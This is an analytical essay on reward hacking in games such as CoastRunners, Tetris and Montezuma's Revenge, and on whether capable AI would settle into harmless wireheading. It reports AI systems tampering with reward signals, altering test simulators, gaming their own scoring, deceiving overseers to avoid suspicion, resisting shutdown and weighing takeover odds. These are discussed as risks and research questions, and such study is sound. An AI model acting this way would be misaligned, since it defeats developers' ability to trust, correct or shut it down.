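The search solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 its highest-scoring route used the bug. This is strong evidence that a search for points will find such a loop if it can reach one. It is weaker evidence of what a trained agent would do, because the program only stored sequences of button presses. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the bugged routes before they trained any network, and the trained policies averaged 43,763 points, above the human expert average of 34,900.

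In another version of the experiment, the search also received the player's position, room, level and keys. It favoured situations from the furthest level it had reached, dividing a situation's selection weight by ten for each level behind that. Every run completed at least seven levels. The bug was still in the game, but none of the highest-scoring routes used it. The search had found more points in the new levels it was steered towards than in the treasure room.

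In *First return, then explore* (2020), policies trained with a newer version of Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points on the game, more than the human record of 1,219,200 that Toromanoff and colleagues had listed a year earlier.

### The cases side by side

Only the second Q*bert agent and the Montezuma's Revenge search clearly relied on a bug, and both triggered it with ordinary moves. As far as the accounts show, the other agents collected rewards that the scoring offered.

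| System | Kind of optimiser | Source of reward | Repeated behaviour | Used a bug? | Stayed inside the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (1998) | Reinforcement learning | Bonus for approaching a goal | Riding in circles | No | Yes |
| Football robot (1990s) | Unclear | Bonus for touching the ball | Vibrating against the ball | No | Apparently |
| CoastRunners (2016) | Reinforcement learning | Game score from targets | Circling through three targets | No | Yes |
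| Boat-race grid (2017) | Reinforcement learning | 3 per arrow tile, −1 per step | Stepping on and off one tile | No | Yes |
| Q*bert, first exploit (2018) | Evolution strategy | Game score | Luring an enemy off the platform | No | Yes |
| Q*bert, second exploit (2018) | Evolution strategy | Game score | Jumping between blinking platforms | Yes | Legal moves, faulty game |
| Bank Heist (2019) | Reinforcement learning | Clipped game score | Taking the same bonus | No | Yes |
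| Elevator Action (2019) | Reinforcement learning | Clipped game score | Collecting a small reward in a loop | None reported | Apparently |
| Montezuma's Revenge (2019) | Random search with an archive | Game score | Collecting gems in the treasure room | Yes | Legal moves, faulty game |
| Video Pinball (2019) | Reinforcement learning | Game score | Nudging the ball over a switch | No | Yes |

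## The view that reward exploiters settle down and do no harm

The exploits in these games ended in small, repetitive routines. Some people expect far more capable systems to end up the same way, mostly for reasons unrelated to games. The best-known version of this view comes from the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach's name for the idea, given in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, refers to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

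The joke is aimed at a serious thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories because its only goal is to have more paperclips. In Bach's view, such an AI would see how much work this was and change itself until it no longer cared about paperclips.

### Why tampering looks like the better deal

*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to present the argument as charitably as possible, uses the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise smiles. The AI could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces. It could also feed its cameras pictures of smiles, raise its smile counter directly or bribe someone to change its source code. The argument is that for every catastrophe that might bring in reward, some way of wireheading is faster and more likely to work.

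The essay's argument doesn't have to assume a lazy AI, though one reader objected to the words "bother" and "harder" and asked whether it does. Suppose that reward can't exceed 1 per step, that tampering takes 10 steps and works 99 percent of the time, and that taking over the world's factories takes 1,000 steps and works half the time. Either route, if it works, yields a reward of 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 90 for tampering and 0.002 for the factories. With γ = 0.999, it is about 980 and 184. Tampering has the higher expected value because it yields reward sooner and more reliably, even if effort carries no penalty.

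But the agent can tamper with its reward signal first and take over the factories afterwards. The calculation shows why it would start with the signal, but not whether it would then rest or use its spare time to protect the signal.

The argument also depends on reward having a ceiling. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of wireheading, describes a machine that converts all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger reward number. Even with a ceiling, an agent that has permanently reached it is indifferent between all the actions that keep it there, so it has no more reason to stay still than to act.

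### Manheim's safety valve

In 2019 the risk researcher David Manheim built a more careful argument on Bach's slogan. He reasoned that an AI smart enough to hack its reward has no need to become smarter, so a hackable reward might stop it before it becomes dangerous. Manheim described this as at least a mild safety valve. But he concluded that research that makes AI systems uninterested in tampering could remove this protection, so moderate progress in safety might be far more dangerous than very little. He was fairly confident that an unsafe AI would tamper with its reward before it found more distant ways to increase it, but called the conclusion about safety research the most speculative part of his argument.

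People keep arriving at this idea independently. In 2022 a self-described occasional lurker on the forum LessWrong asked, in a post titled *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, why a superintelligent agent wouldn't just increase its own reward number in a loop. If it did, the most common failure in advanced AI would be a system that "bricks" itself, meaning it stops responding to commands and loses interest in everything else. Better safeguards would only delay this, because a smarter agent would get through them and brick itself anyway. A reply pointed to the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which led the questioner to Manheim's post, which seemed to be about the same thing.

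Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already replied to Manheim that hackable rewards would not be much of a safeguard. An AI that has hacked its reward would probably want to protect itself and the hacked signal from its operators, and the only sure way to do that is to take over everything and leave no other agents that could interfere. If it didn't want to protect them, its builders would shut it down and try a different design, which would probably still be unsafe.

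Another commenter suggested that the AI could instead hack its own predictions so that it expected to survive with certainty, and then it would not need to conquer anything. Dai replied that an agent would judge this change by its current predictions, under which a false belief in its own survival brings no extra reward.

The commenter then described a robot that gets reward for seeing blue. If the robot holds a blue screen in front of its camera, it has to stop people from taking the screen away, and the commenter agreed that Dai's argument covers this case. If it instead rewrites its own code so that the reward is always a large constant, it may no longer care about anything outside itself. This is probably the best candidate for harmless idleness, but only if the rewrite also stops the robot from caring how long the constant will last. If the robot still adds up reward over future steps,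 it would lose a great deal of reward by being switched off.

A robot that stops acting might still leave something active behind. Another commenter imagined an AI that first builds a helper whose goal is to keep current flowing in one of the AI's wires. If the AI then burns out its own circuits, the helper retrieves them from the rubbish and uses every resource it can get to power and protect them.

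*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a newer version of Dai's reply, which also makes the period before any tampering look less reassuring. It compares a reward-driven AI to a bear that does tricks for fish and realises that it can just take the fish. An AI that controls the memory holding its reward can get the maximum reward at every step, forever, instead of only when it satisfies a request. The prospect alone gives it reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. Meanwhile, it might look well behaved and work for ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion.

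Manheim replied to Dai that superintelligence is the result of training, so a system has to get through a long period of being less capable without wireheading, and it may find an easy exploit then. Dai thought this made more sense than Bach's slogan. But people build AI to do useful things, so they will close off whatever exploits they find, whether or not safety researchers help them.

Yampolskiy recounts the case of Eurisko, which supports both Manheim's view and Dai's. Douglas Lenat developed the program in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. He would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. As Manheim would expect, a program with very low capability tampered with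 its goal and then really did go idle. As Dai would expect, Lenat then moved the code that judged success to a place where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

Eurisko sometimes stayed active when it corrupted its own scoring. One of its rules did nothing except search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. The rule earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything good that happened in the system.

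### From the games to advanced AI

*The Lebowski Theorem* argues from thought experiments, and neither Bach nor Manheim cites the paused Tetris game or the circling boat. Yampolskiy comes closest to arguing from games. The survey describes an "infinite loop of reward collecting", in which a system finds a simple action that gives immediate reward and repeats it endlessly, with the example of scripts that collect reward points in online games. But Yampolskiy lists the loop among the dangers of wireheading, along with the possibility that a machine kills people to protect its reward channel.

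The argument from games to harmless idleness therefore has no clear author. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. The exploiting agents found the cheapest source of reward.
2. Having found it, they stopped exploring.
3. The resulting behaviour was repetitive and contained.
4. More capable agents will find cheaper sources still.

So more capable agents will also settle into something repetitive and contained.

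Training or search led these agents to a source of reward that was easy to find, but not necessarily the best one available. The lagoon gave the boat more reward than the racecourse did, but the Bank Heist loop scored poorly, and the exploit in the boat-race grid earned no more than driving laps.

In a reinforcement learner, exploring usually means trying some actions that don't currently look best. The designers' settings largely determine how often this happens, so a learner that has stopped exploring is not necessarily satisfied. Murphy's planner kept searching throughout its pause in Bubble Bobble. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that an agent that keeps exploiting a flaw could cause additional problems in systems that run for a long time.

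The boat's behaviour was certainly repetitive, but it was also fairly destructive within the game. It stayed inside the game, but any agent would have done so, which makes this weak evidence about the boat's inclinations.

Even if all of this held for small agents, extending it to capable ones would need separate support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that this gives little reassurance about capable agents. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their informal example, a humanoid robot without a good objective is dangerous only if it is competent. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, useless but safe. If the robot is superintelligent and expertly maximises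 some arbitrary reward, it may rearrange the world into something that people could not live with.

Marklund and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that an imperfect reward is safe to give a sufficiently capable agent only if the designer conveys a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and picks a policy that maximises its expected reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that settles for less. It also assumes that most outcomes are nearly worthless to the designer, and whether that is true of the real world is open to dispute.

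Their example of an AI that maintains software for a power grid is easier to compare with the games. The AI gets reward for fewer outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both are simple tricks, like those in the games, and the AI might well do nothing else afterwards. The grid would still be at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent can therefore do great harm even if it then settles down, as the idle view predicts.

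### An agent that would refuse to wirehead

In the reply, Dai accepts that a capable AI would hack its reward but disagrees about what would happen next. Steve Omohundro, who works on self-improving AI systems, thought many such systems wouldn't hack their reward at all.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a chess-playing robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make this number as large as possible, it can increase the number and stop playing, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. In a related paper that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro adds that the robot would predict that after such a change it would spend its time increasing the counter and win no games, so it would work hard to prevent the change.

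Omohundro expects such a robot to resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off, and to acquire resources without much regard for whom it hurts. The Lebowski theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because the robot has no desire to hack its own reward.

Yampolskiy doubts that a goal about the world would keep an agent from wireheading. He argues that even an AI that judged changes to its own reward function correctly 99 percent of the time would make a mistake almost immediately if it made trillions of decisions per second. But few of those decisions would be about changing its own goals, and the agent could check the important ones more carefully. His argument does show that an agent needs foresight as well as the right goal to refuse to wirehead.

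*The Lebowski Theorem* offers a better defense of the idle view. It argues that an AI rewarded for the number on a counter would have no obvious reason to care about the goal behind the number. And if an AI can understand winning at chess well enough to reject every form of cheating, it should also be able to understand an instruction to avoid catastrophes. The essay also gives the opposing argument, that designers would have many chances to get the safeguards wrong and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

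The disagreement is about what training makes an agent value. The agents in the games provide little evidence on this, because their designers optimised them for a score or for values in memory. They had no separate goal, such as winning races, that could have made the exploit unattractive.

### Agents that are easy to satisfy

In 2026 the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research proposed a way for developers to bring about the harmless behaviour that supporters of the idle view hope for. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended wish for a high score to human hunger, because people who have enough to eat rarely steal food. Developers could guarantee the AI a high score for each task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

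To find the right payment, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If it has no other unintended wants, it should then prefer to cooperate as long as

p < 0.99 × c

where p is its estimate of the chance that it could seize control, and c is how strongly it believes that the developers will keep their promise. At c = 0.9, it needs about an 89 percent chance of success before rebellion becomes attractive. At c = 0.5, about 50 percent is enough. Trust therefore matters as much as the payment.

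The method relies on the agent having a short horizon and wants that start afresh with each task. An AI that wanted its weights (the numbers that make up its neural network) stored permanently could not take part in such trials, since developers will either store them or not. The agent's ambitions must also be modest, because developers can easily grant a good grade but not influence over future AI systems. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part may leave the desire for power to drive its behaviour, although the AI would still have something to lose if developers caught it. Redwood Research does not expect the arrangement to work once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

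A drawback of this plan is that a satisfied AI might stop working too early. For example, it might give up after its code has failed the tests ten times because it no longer needs a high score. The plan works best if the AI also wants to help, and can do so more freely once it stops worrying about its score.

The companion proposal, in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, is for developers to teach the AI, before reinforcement learning begins, to want a high score on its current task. The hope is that any reward hacking during training will strengthen this wish instead of a more dangerous one, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. In deployment, developers would tell the AI that it gets the maximum score whatever it does, though they might exclude dangerous behaviour from this guarantee.

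The design specifies that the AI should care about its score only within the current episode and be content once the score reaches 1. The score is whatever the developers' scoring rule would give the work, not a stored number, much as a student may care about having earned a good grade even if the teacher records it wrongly. This partly answers Dai's objection, since the AI has no stored score to tamper with and no hacked signal to defend. However, the AI has to believe what the developers tell it about the rule.

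Nobody yet knows whether training can produce such a motive without displacing better ones, and Redwood Research was still running experiments when it published the proposal. The plan would also fail if reward hacking were mostly a reflex. An AI that has learned to end a program early whenever its tests fail, without considering the score, will keep doing so even after someone promises it a full score.

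## The view that the games left the agents nothing else to do

On this view, the paused Tetris program and the circling boat are poor evidence about agents with more to choose from, because no action available to them would have served them better. They could not protect their reward from outside interference, gather resources or stop anyone from switching them off. Their situation therefore differs from that of an AI that could try to seize control but accepts a guaranteed score instead.

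### What the agents could and couldn't do

Murphy's search chose only among sequences of presses on eight buttons, so none of its candidate futures contained an instruction to overwrite a byte of memory or contact another machine. The rest of the software did much more, including sending work over network connections to helper processes on the same computer, but Murphy had written all of that in advance.

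The boat's agent worked inside a much more open system, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which let an agent operate a remote desktop by reading the pixels on the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. An agent could in principle use the same interface to browse the web or type into a terminal, but it usually had a much narrower choice of actions. OpenAI's starter agent for browser games had six by default: pressing one of the four arrow keys, pressing the X key, or pressing no key. OpenAI doesn't list the keys that the boat's agent had, but it reports no actions beyond steering.

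The platform couldn't read a browser game's score from memory because every game stored it differently, so a neural network read the digits off the screen and software passed the number to the agent. An agent with free use of the mouse and keyboard might have found a way to display a larger number in that part of the screen, which would have been reward tampering. This agent had only the steering keys, so it had to hit targets. The short list of keys probably did more to confine the boat than the container that held the game. The container was not an especially strong barrier, since OpenAI told users to start it with extra privileges on the host machine so that the browser would work.

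To control or protect its reward, an agent would have needed to reach at least some of the following. The designers didn't intend any sequence of actions to reach them.

| What the agent would need to reach | Why it matters | Tetris program | Boat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the score | Sets the reward directly | Could read it, but change it only by playing | Could change it only by playing |
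| Emulator or browser | Runs the game and its rules | Saved and restored by a fixed routine | No known access |
| Power supply | Losing it ends all reward | No access | No access |
| Experimenter | Can stop the run or correct the score | No access | No access |
| Other computers | Could hold copies or add resources | No access through the search | No known access |

### A player outside the game and an agent inside the world

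*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can change him.

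Emmy "is playing real life". Her environment contains her, so she is smaller than it and can't model it in full detail. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so other things in the world can damage or alter her, and she can alter herself, perhaps in ways she would later regret. According to the survey, most theories of rational action assume an agent like Alexei, which it calls "dualistic".

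The idle view and the protective view are both about agents in Emmy's position. The protective view requires that someone could repair the sensor or shut the machine down, and that these events be part of the agent's world. Tetris has no event in which Murphy stops the program. A planner that predicts only what will happen to the console's memory can't foresee or prevent being stopped.

Physically, the game agents were more like Emmy. Murphy's program ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and Murphy stopped the Bubble Bobble run, partly to try other games before a deadline. But the program had no model of the room it was in, and none of the buttons it could press affected the room.

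A more intelligent agent in the same game would have the same limits. If Alexei had only the boat's steering keys and cared only about points, he would also circle in the lagoon, unless he found a higher-scoring route. This is a problem for anyone who uses the games to argue that more capable agents will settle down too. The games can show what a better player does with the same controls, but the disagreement is about a capable agent with many more controls.

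### How much a loop in a narrow game can show

Bayes' rule makes the point more precise. Let q be the probability that someone gives the idle view before hearing about the games. Let a be the probability that an exploiting agent would end up in a loop if the idle view is right, and b the probability if the protective view is right. Suppose for simplicity that one of the two views must be right. After seeing a loop, the probability of the idle view should be

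qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

In a game that offers only steering, both views predict a loop, because even an agent that would like to guard its reward has no way to do so. This means a and b are both close to 1. If q is 0.3, the result is about 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, so observing the loop leaves the probability unchanged.

If the game had included actions that guard the reward, such as disabling a reset switch, and the agent could have learned to use them, a loop with no guarding might have a probability of 0.9 under the idle view and 0.1 under the protective view. Seeing such a loop would raise the probability of the idle view from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

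The 0.9 and 0.1 are only illustrative, but the argument requires that the agent could have learned the guarding actions. If those actions exist but are too hard for the agent to find, b rises back towards 1 and the loop is again uninformative. A test therefore needs wider action spaces and agents competent enough to use them.

The same calculation leaves the protective view at 0.7. Explaining the loops by the lack of alternatives removes some apparent evidence for the idle view but adds none for the protective view. A supporter of the protective view might cite the Tetris pause as guarding, since it kept the agent from losing, but Murphy's scoring probably explains the pause without any such motive.

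In reality, a and b would not be exactly equal. If they were 0.99 and 0.95, a single loop would raise the probability from 0.3 to only 0.31, but sixty independent cases would raise it to about 0.84. The cases aren't independent, though. If agents would guard their reward but loop in one game because it gives them no way to do so, they will loop in similar games for the same reason, so each further example adds very little evidence.

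### Memorable failures are not a random sample

The lists also leave out most cases. For their collection of stories about evolutionary search, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" selection. They explain that most such surprises are never published, because a researcher who finds a bug usually fixes it and continues the original experiment. The stories then spread by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks.

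The public list of specification gaming examples gathers cases from older lists and an online form. Its curator keeps only those that are clearly hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor or surprising.

Suppose that exploiting agents end up in loops 90 percent of the time if the idle view is right and 50 percent of the time if it is wrong. If people write up only the loops, perhaps because a boat going round in circles makes a good video, the list will consist entirely of loops whether or not the view is right. Such a list can show that loops happen with several kinds of optimiser, but not how often they happen or what the same agents did on other occasions.

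Murphy's paper is more useful in this respect because it reports all seven games that Murphy tried. The program left only Tetris paused for good, so that result, though it is the one people retell, was not typical. In Hudson's Adventure Island, the program beat several levels, then lost its last life by jumping into a skull surrounded by fireballs. In The Karate Kid, it used up its strongest kicks early, reached the final round of a tournament and lost. Color a Dinosaur has no score and no way to lose, so a program that tended to go idle when it had nothing to gain might have done so there, but this one coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random.

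Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games, with three long runs for each, and report finding bugs in only one game. This gives some idea of the proportion of games with bugs, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose the games to cover a range of difficulty.

### How firm the boundary was

The claim that the agents had nothing else to do assumes that their buttons and joysticks really did confine them to the game. Marklund and colleagues define a quantity that helps to separate what is possible from what an agent is likely to find. The attainability of an outcome o is

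α(o) = sup ρ(o | π), taken over all policies π

Here ρ(o | π) is the probability that o happens if the agent follows policy π, and "sup" means, in effect, the highest value any policy achieves. An outcome has an attainability of 0.8 if the best policy for bringing it about succeeds 80 percent of the time. Giving an agent more actions cannot reduce attainability, because its old policies are all still available.

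In Nintendo's Tetris, it is possible to overwrite the score by means other than playing, though Murphy probably assumed that the program had no chance of doing so. TechSpot reported in 2024 that human players had changed the game's running code using only the controller. Murphy's program had no realistic prospect of doing this because it was a weak player that looked at most about 13 seconds ahead and never cleared a line. Being limited to the controller would not have stopped a much stronger player.

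Some agents did find actions their designers hadn't foreseen, and the Q*bert bug is only one example. In Super Mario Bros., the game counts Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. Murphy's program used this to bounce Mario off an enemy above his head and onto a platform he would otherwise have missed.

Lehman and colleagues describe a clearer case of an agent affecting something outside its game. In tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player whose only actions were moves on the board learned to play extremely far away. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to expand their record of the board to include the distant square, so they crashed and lost the game.

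These exceptions weaken the argument somewhat. A designer's list of what an agent can do is likely to be incomplete, and optimisation is good at finding actions missing from it. It would be more accurate to say that the games left the agents little else that they could find to do. Still, Mario's bounce and the distant tic-tac-toe move only helped the agents play or win. Neither let an agent stop an experimenter from ending the run, so the exceptions don't make the loops evidence for idleness again.

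### When an exploit stops being benign

Most published reward hacks are benign, and designers can usually fix a flaw once someone has found it. Marklund and colleagues ask under what conditions the next, unknown flaw would be catastrophic. Their answer builds on the contrast between the untrained robot and the superintelligent one. They call a policy or reward function uninformed if it reflects no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They expect expert maximisation of an uninformed reward function to turn out much worse than an uninformed policy, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two outcomes.

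In a boat race, a boat that expertly maximises an arbitrary number hardly differs from one steered by an untrained network. Either might circle, crash or sit still, and neither causes the designer any loss outside the game. By this definition, a catastrophe is almost impossible in CoastRunners, however capable the agent becomes, so it's not surprising that the exploit was harmless.

For environments where the gap is large, their main theorem gives a minimum for how much the designer has to communicate. Let r* be the reward function that captures what the designer really wants, and r̂ the one that the agent maximises. If the expected result is at least as good as the safety threshold S, then

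I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(S ‖ B) / A

- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the two reward functions, which is the least number of bits about r* that the designer must have conveyed.
- B is the average result, by the designer's standards, of expertly maximising the best uninformed reward function, plus half a standard deviation.
- D(S ‖ B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two weighted coins are if one lands heads with probability S and the other with probability B. It increases as B approaches zero.
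- A is the largest expected attainability of any outcome, which means attainability averaged over all the environments that the agent might turn out to be in.

The proof requires the designer's reward for each outcome to be an independent draw from a single distribution. It also requires r* to be independent of what the environment makes attainable.

If S is 0.5 and B is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If A is 1, a couple of bits might be enough to specify a safe reward, but if A is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits. D is divided by A because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. On average, the agent has to go through 1/A of them before it reaches one that it can bring about. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI that maintains software, describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes,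 and the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on the numbers. The 2.3 billion bits in the example above are only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text developers use to train a large language model, although most of that text isn't about what the designer wants. The requirement reaches billions of terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare as well as hard to attain.

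The independence conditions are also hard to accept for real systems. A designer who likes one version of a working power grid will almost certainly like another that differs by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that this grouping barely helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

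The result depends mostly on that last assumption. Suppose a group contains 1,000 acceptable outcomes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The chance that the agent can reach the group is still 1 in 1,000 if the outcomes are all attainable or unattainable together, but about 63 percent if their chances are independent. With independent chances, the list of alternatives shrinks from around 1,000 groups to one or two. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between. People also tend to want things that resemble what already exists, such as a grid that keeps running, and these are often attainable. This conflicts with the condition that wishes and attainability are independent.

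Marklund and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The designer in their model writes the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, while real developers can watch a system and correct its objective. Developers also usually deploy a system with fixed parameters after training. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would behave as though it were.

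### Competence, and how to limit it

According to Marklund and colleagues, simple or random behaviour is safe under their conditions, and the danger comes from competence. If an AI that maintains a power company's software does nothing, engineers keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to produce a code change that the engineers would accept.

This is plausible for an agent that has to write working software before it can affect anything. It is less plausible for an agent with a button that disconnects a city, since pressing buttons at random would soon trigger it. Powerful controls can therefore make an incompetent agent dangerous, while weak enough controls can keep even a very competent agent harmless. The boat was reasonably competent at scoring points and had weak controls, so its harmlessness can't show whether a designer should rely on competence or on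 weak controls.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a designer can do better than uninformed behaviour without conveying a huge amount of information, by limiting how hard the agent optimises. In their model, the agent picks a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected reward under r̂) − D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the starting distribution, spread evenly over the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. The number λ sets the pressure to optimise. Suppose there are only two such policies, and the imperfect reward gives one of them 1 and the other 0. With λ = 0, the agent picks each policy half the time. With λ = 1, it picks the favoured policy 73 percent of the time, and with λ = 5, more than 99 percent.

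They call their result Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some reward function and some λ above zero will make the agent do better on average than the uninformed baseline. This holds as long as the policies that looked equally good at the start have some chance of turning out differently. The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, and the improvement may be tiny.

Developers already use rough versions of this idea when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, or stop training early. Both methods make the system less useful as well as less risky. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, by contrast, put no penalty on how far their Atari networks changed from their starting point, and ran each search on 400 processors for ten hours. The networks could exploit the game as thoroughly as the search allowed, but their only available actions were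 joystick moves.

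## The view that the loops were learned habits or errors

On this view, the boat agent may not have been pursuing anything. Asking what it would have done with more controls assumes that it was pursuing reward and would have used them to get more. If the agent neither represented its reward nor chose to rest once it had some, the cases are poor evidence about an agent that understands how its reward works and can control it.

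### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming something the agent wants. It makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. One of the simplest training rules, REINFORCE, shows how:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is a small step size, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The return G only sets how far to move θ in that direction.

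Suppose a policy is equally likely to steer left or right in some state. It steers left, and a return of 3 follows. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one adjustable number per action, the probability of steering left in that state rises from 50 to about 57 percent. The policy still computes its next action from what it observes, without using the return. Many such updates could produce a boat that circles reliably even though nothing in its network represents points.

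Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours heading for red objects as strongly as pursuing reward. In the lagoon, hitting targets always earned points. One could test which the boat had learned to pursue by making the targets worthless after training and seeing whether it still hit them. OpenAI reported no such test, but a boat that was no longer learning would probably have kept hitting them, unless the score on the screen affected its steering.

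Turner applies the argument to wireheading with the example of an AI that puts away trash while a human rewards it by pressing a button. Training has strengthened its routines for finding and moving trash. If the AI works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons and neglect the trash. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as Omohundro's chess robot would refuse to alter its count of wins.

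If Turner is right, the idle view fails at an earlier step than the one its critics usually dispute, because most trained agents would never try to take control of their reward. But they might still guard the reward button. Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote to the essay that the AI would probably want control of it to prevent unwelcome changes to its values.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. Turner argues that they don't apply to real-world agents, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. This argument is weaker for the games, since an agent can die in Q*bert thousands of times and the boat-race grid has only 32 combinations of cell and action.

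That grid also shows that it is hard to infer a loop's cause from the loop itself. Leike and colleagues trained two learners on it, A2C and Rainbow, and both ended up stepping back and forth. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using a more elaborate version of the rule above. Rainbow predicts the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, so its choices depend on an estimate of reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods like A2C, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The essay's argument therefore applies to the boat only if OpenAI trained it with a similar method.

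### How learners and planners get stuck

A learner can strengthen only behavior it has tried. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start and no reward anywhere else. An agent trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. In the rule above, G would be zero every time, so the policy would never change.

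Finding a small reward early can be just as limiting. Suppose a boat turns back towards a loop 95 percent of the time, and has to turn the other way at 20 points in a row to reach a better reward. It will succeed about once in 10²⁶ attempts, so it will never find the better reward. The policy is at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse and the large change that would improve it never happens. This is a good explanation of the low-scoring loops in Bank Heist and Seaquest, but it fits the lagoon less well, since circling there outscored normal racing.

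Planners can get stuck in loops because they don't look far enough ahead. Suppose a loop pays 3 points every 10 steps and a finish line 100 steps away pays 100. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead calculates 15 points for circling and none for driving on, so it circles, and after each circuit the comparison is the same. If it looked 100 steps ahead, it would calculate 30 points for circling and 100 for finishing, and it would drive to the finish.

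A trained network can also act too soon. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network placed it about four steps too early. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move prevented this mistake.

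The same network sometimes walks in circles because this gives it time to find a better plan, not because it is stuck. The pause in Bubble Bobble also looks idle but has the same effect. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and solving the level earns 10, so a short delay is worthwhile if it prevents a push that makes the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan changed 60 percent faster during these cycles than at other times. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for doing nothing than for moving, it stood still for more of the delay.

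### The noisy television

In the maze, Burda and colleagues got much better results by adding a reward for curiosity. The agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and its reward is the size of its own prediction error:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the image at step t, aₜ is the action, φ condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the agent's prediction of the next such list. As the agent gets used to a room, its prediction errors shrink and the bonus fades, which drives it to look elsewhere. With this bonus added to the reward for reaching the goal, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

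The researchers then added a television to the maze, and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so the television kept giving it reward. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The effect was weaker than in the thought experiment behind the test, in which the agent can't resist the television.

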